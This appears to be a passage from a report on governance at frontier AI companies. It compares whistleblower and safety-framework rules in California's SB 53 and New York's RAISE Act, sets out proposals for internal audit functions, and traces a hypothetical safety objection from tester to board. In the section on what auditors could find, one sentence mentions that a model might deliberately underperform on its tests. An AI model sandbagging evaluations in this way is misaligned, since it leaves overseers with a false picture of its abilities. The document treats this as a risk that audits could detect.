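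The act protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues with authority to investigate. Its list doesn't include journalists or independent safety organizations, and contact with such outsiders was a central issue in OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes the act more broadly than its text, saying that it stops companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep employees from speaking publicly.

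### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that most of the changes brought it closer to California's law. The amendments also reduced the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

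Like California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes their internal governance practices. New York's wording is slightly stricter because companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas SB 53 requires them only to describe how they approach it.

New York's amended RAISE Act has no employee protections of its own. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts California's whistleblower rules with New York's requirement that developers register and disclose corporate information. New York's general whistleblower law still applies, but the RAISE Act does not require developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel or pass complaints to their directors.

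New York may make up for some of this through supervision. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will receive summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can also write rules requiring further reports. If it asked how often executives overruled their safety staff, it would learn more than from an organization chart. Wiley notes that the act is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace state AI laws with a single federal one.

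### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett, who proposed applying the three lines model to AI developers, recommends more changes than any of these rules require. He wants the executives in charge of research or products to be responsible for the risks, and prefers not to split that responsibility between several people. A chief risk officer would be the single person accountable for the risk management process. At a large technology company, the existing risk team would cover harm to society as well as lawsuits and bad press. He advises against creating a separate AI risk team because he thinks it could make responsibility less clear.

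In his version of the model, the corporate risk team would take on the extra work without the safety researchers, so it isn't a plan for folding them into ERM. That team's lack of technical skill is a bigger problem under the European code, because the monitoring executive is supposed to conduct the risk assessments as well as review them.

Schuett considers internal audit the most valuable part of the model. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) observed that no frontier developer seemed to have one.

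Auditors could identify tests that are weaker than they look. A company may never test for some abilities, or may run a test whose results don't carry over to real use. The people running the test may have helped build the model and want to launch it. A model might also deliberately underperform. Auditors could examine how staff choose their tests, try to predict later results from early ones, and sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the results. They could also check whether a company keeps its promises to pause, since pausing is expensive and executives therefore have a strong incentive to decide that safeguards are good enough.

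Internal audit would also give directors a second source of information. The CRO tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit reports on how reliable the CRO's figures are. Without internal audit, part-time directors depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear.

Finally, a worried employee could go to the auditors. Suppose an engineer thinks a model is showing signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire anyone who says so. The auditors don't work for the research lead, and they can take the matter to the board without sensitive information leaving the company. Schuett acknowledges that this isn't a typical job for internal auditors.

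Schuett also acknowledges that auditors take up the time of senior researchers and executives, who may resent them. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that delayed the release by weeks or months more. But he argues that a delay can also help the company, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example only weakly supports safety audits, because investors were reacting to an embarrassing product rather than a dangerous one.

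Senior managers can also capture internal auditors by finding informal ways to influence them. Schuett recommends outside auditors and testers as a safeguard. The benefits depend on hiring able people, but very few candidates understand both auditing and AI.

Schuett mentions only one study of the wider model's results, which covers the 500 largest companies in Denmark. Companies that followed first- and second-line practices more closely did better financially, but the study didn't show that they caused less harm.

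### Designing an audit team

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) at Arcadia Impact, an organization in London, describe what such a team might look like, starting with what it should check. Auditors can examine the model itself, for example by assessing whether its safety tests reflect its real abilities. They can examine the systems around it, such as access controls and the incident response team. Or they can examine governance, including who approves a release and whether staff can escalate an objection.

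Checking the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the findings go out of date quickly and the work is likely to delay launches. Governance audits are cheaper and stay useful for longer, but they can miss what is happening in practice. In 2017, the credit reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written policies, but hackers exploited a known software flaw it had not fixed. Gomez and colleagues therefore think developers need both.

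Gomez and colleagues favor an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The head of audit would report to the board, and the auditors' rewards wouldn't depend on launches. Insiders know the company and can work within its security systems, while outsiders supply missing skills and make the results more credible. A company can also change its approach as it grows. The British bank Monzo started with an outside provider in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

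Auditors' conclusions depend largely on what they are allowed to see. Policies and organization charts show how a company intends to make decisions. Auditors need interviews and incident records to find out whether people follow those plans, and test results and system logs to check the technical claims. But if auditors have access to a model's weights, a thief might reach the weights through the auditors. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, time limits and different levels of access. If a company still refuses access, the auditors should state that they can give only limited assurance.

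Timing is harder to solve. Auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. At that pace, a developer would release about three models between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or roughly 40% to 50% of the time between releases. More frequent audits would take safety staff away from their work. Auditors are therefore better placed to fix the process for the next model than to stop the current one, unless they have followed that model from the start.

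### One objection, from tester to board

Suppose the developer in the malware case has adopted all this. Its framework forbids releasing a model that fulfils more than 1% of malicious requests. Two weeks before launch, a tester rephrases the requests and finds that the model fulfils 3% of them. The product lead thinks her test is unrealistic and wants to go ahead with the launch.

The tester takes her results to the risk function, whose staff repeat the test. They agree that some of the requests were far-fetched, but the model still fulfils 2% of the rest. The CRO tells the product lead that the release would break the limit. The chief executive sides with the product lead, so the CRO uses the direct line to the board's risk committee.

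The head of audit, who has been following the project, tells the committee that the new test is sound. The committee delays the launch by a month while engineers add safeguards, and asks the auditors to find out why the original test missed the problem.

Everyone in this version did their job. The objection could have died at any of these points:

| Who | What they should do | How the objection could die |
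|---|---|---|
| Tester | Report the result | She softens it or says nothing, fearing for her career |
| Product lead | Fix the problem or pass the disagreement on | He orders an easier test and the model passes |
| Risk function | Repeat the test and question both sides | Its staff can't judge the test and accept his view |
| CRO | Take the dispute to the chief executive and the board | The CRO settles for a promise to fix the model after launch |
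| Internal audit | Tell the board whether the evidence is reliable | The auditors start too late to finish before launch |
| Board committee | Delay the launch, require safeguards or accept the risk | The directors hear too late, or trust the chief executive |

Rough numbers show which of these points matters most. Suppose the product lead accepts 30% of sound objections. When he doesn't, the tester goes to the risk function 60% of the time, its staff agree with her 60% of the time, the CRO takes the dispute to the board 70% of the time, and the board acts on 60% of those disputes. The chance that an objection succeeds is then:

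30% + 70% × (60% × 60% × 70% × 60%) ≈ 41%

All the extra structure has added only 11 percentage points. Now suppose that every unresolved objection automatically goes to the risk function, and then to the board if the risk function agrees with the tester. Nobody has to find the courage to escalate it:

30% + 70% × (60% × 60%) ≈ 55%

Automatic referral more than doubles the benefit, even though the risk staff and directors judge no better than before. It would also create more work, and testers might raise more weak objections if escalating them had no downside. Neither of the two state laws requires automatic referral, nor do the European code's rules on dividing responsibility. A developer could commit to it in its framework, and SB 53 would then make that commitment enforceable.

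SB 53's employee protections might not help this tester much. The act counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and in this case a person is asking for the malware. The attack would also have to threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. She would have a better case if she reported that the company was about to break its own framework, because that would violate the act however much damage the malware did.

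### Objections to the proposals

Critics of the three lines model doubt that auditors have the technical skill to challenge AI researchers. Schuett proposes hiring both auditors and AI specialists and training each group in the other's field. Auditors could also use AI tools. Gomez and colleagues add that checking access controls or release decisions takes less specialized knowledge than checking a model. This is a good answer for governance audits, which could at least reveal that executives had replaced a test after a failure. Someone would still have to judge whether the new test was worse, and the company's own researchers may be best able to do that.

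Extra lines could also blur responsibility. The product lead may rely on the risk function to catch problems, while the risk function relies on the auditors. Schuett responds that clear roles would close gaps, because without them two teams can each think the other is handling a risk. For catastrophic risks, he would rather have two teams duplicate some work than have neither do it. But clear roles don't stop people from becoming less careful, as may have happened at banks that appointed CROs. The European code's approach seems sensible because the people who run research and product development still own the risks, however many others check them.

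Compliance rules may also reward paperwork. SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalize companies for failing to publish documents, making misleading statements or breaking their own frameworks. A company can avoid all three violations by publishing a modest framework and following it exactly. Schuett is also concerned about box-ticking, and thinks internal audit can help because auditors can attend meetings and interview staff as well as read reports. The outside panel that reviewed Boeing did roughly this when it found engineers whose supervisors had changed only on paper. But a company could limit its auditors to checking that forms are signed. The directors approve the audit plan, so they can prevent this by asking the auditors to pick ten safety objections a year and trace what happened to each one.
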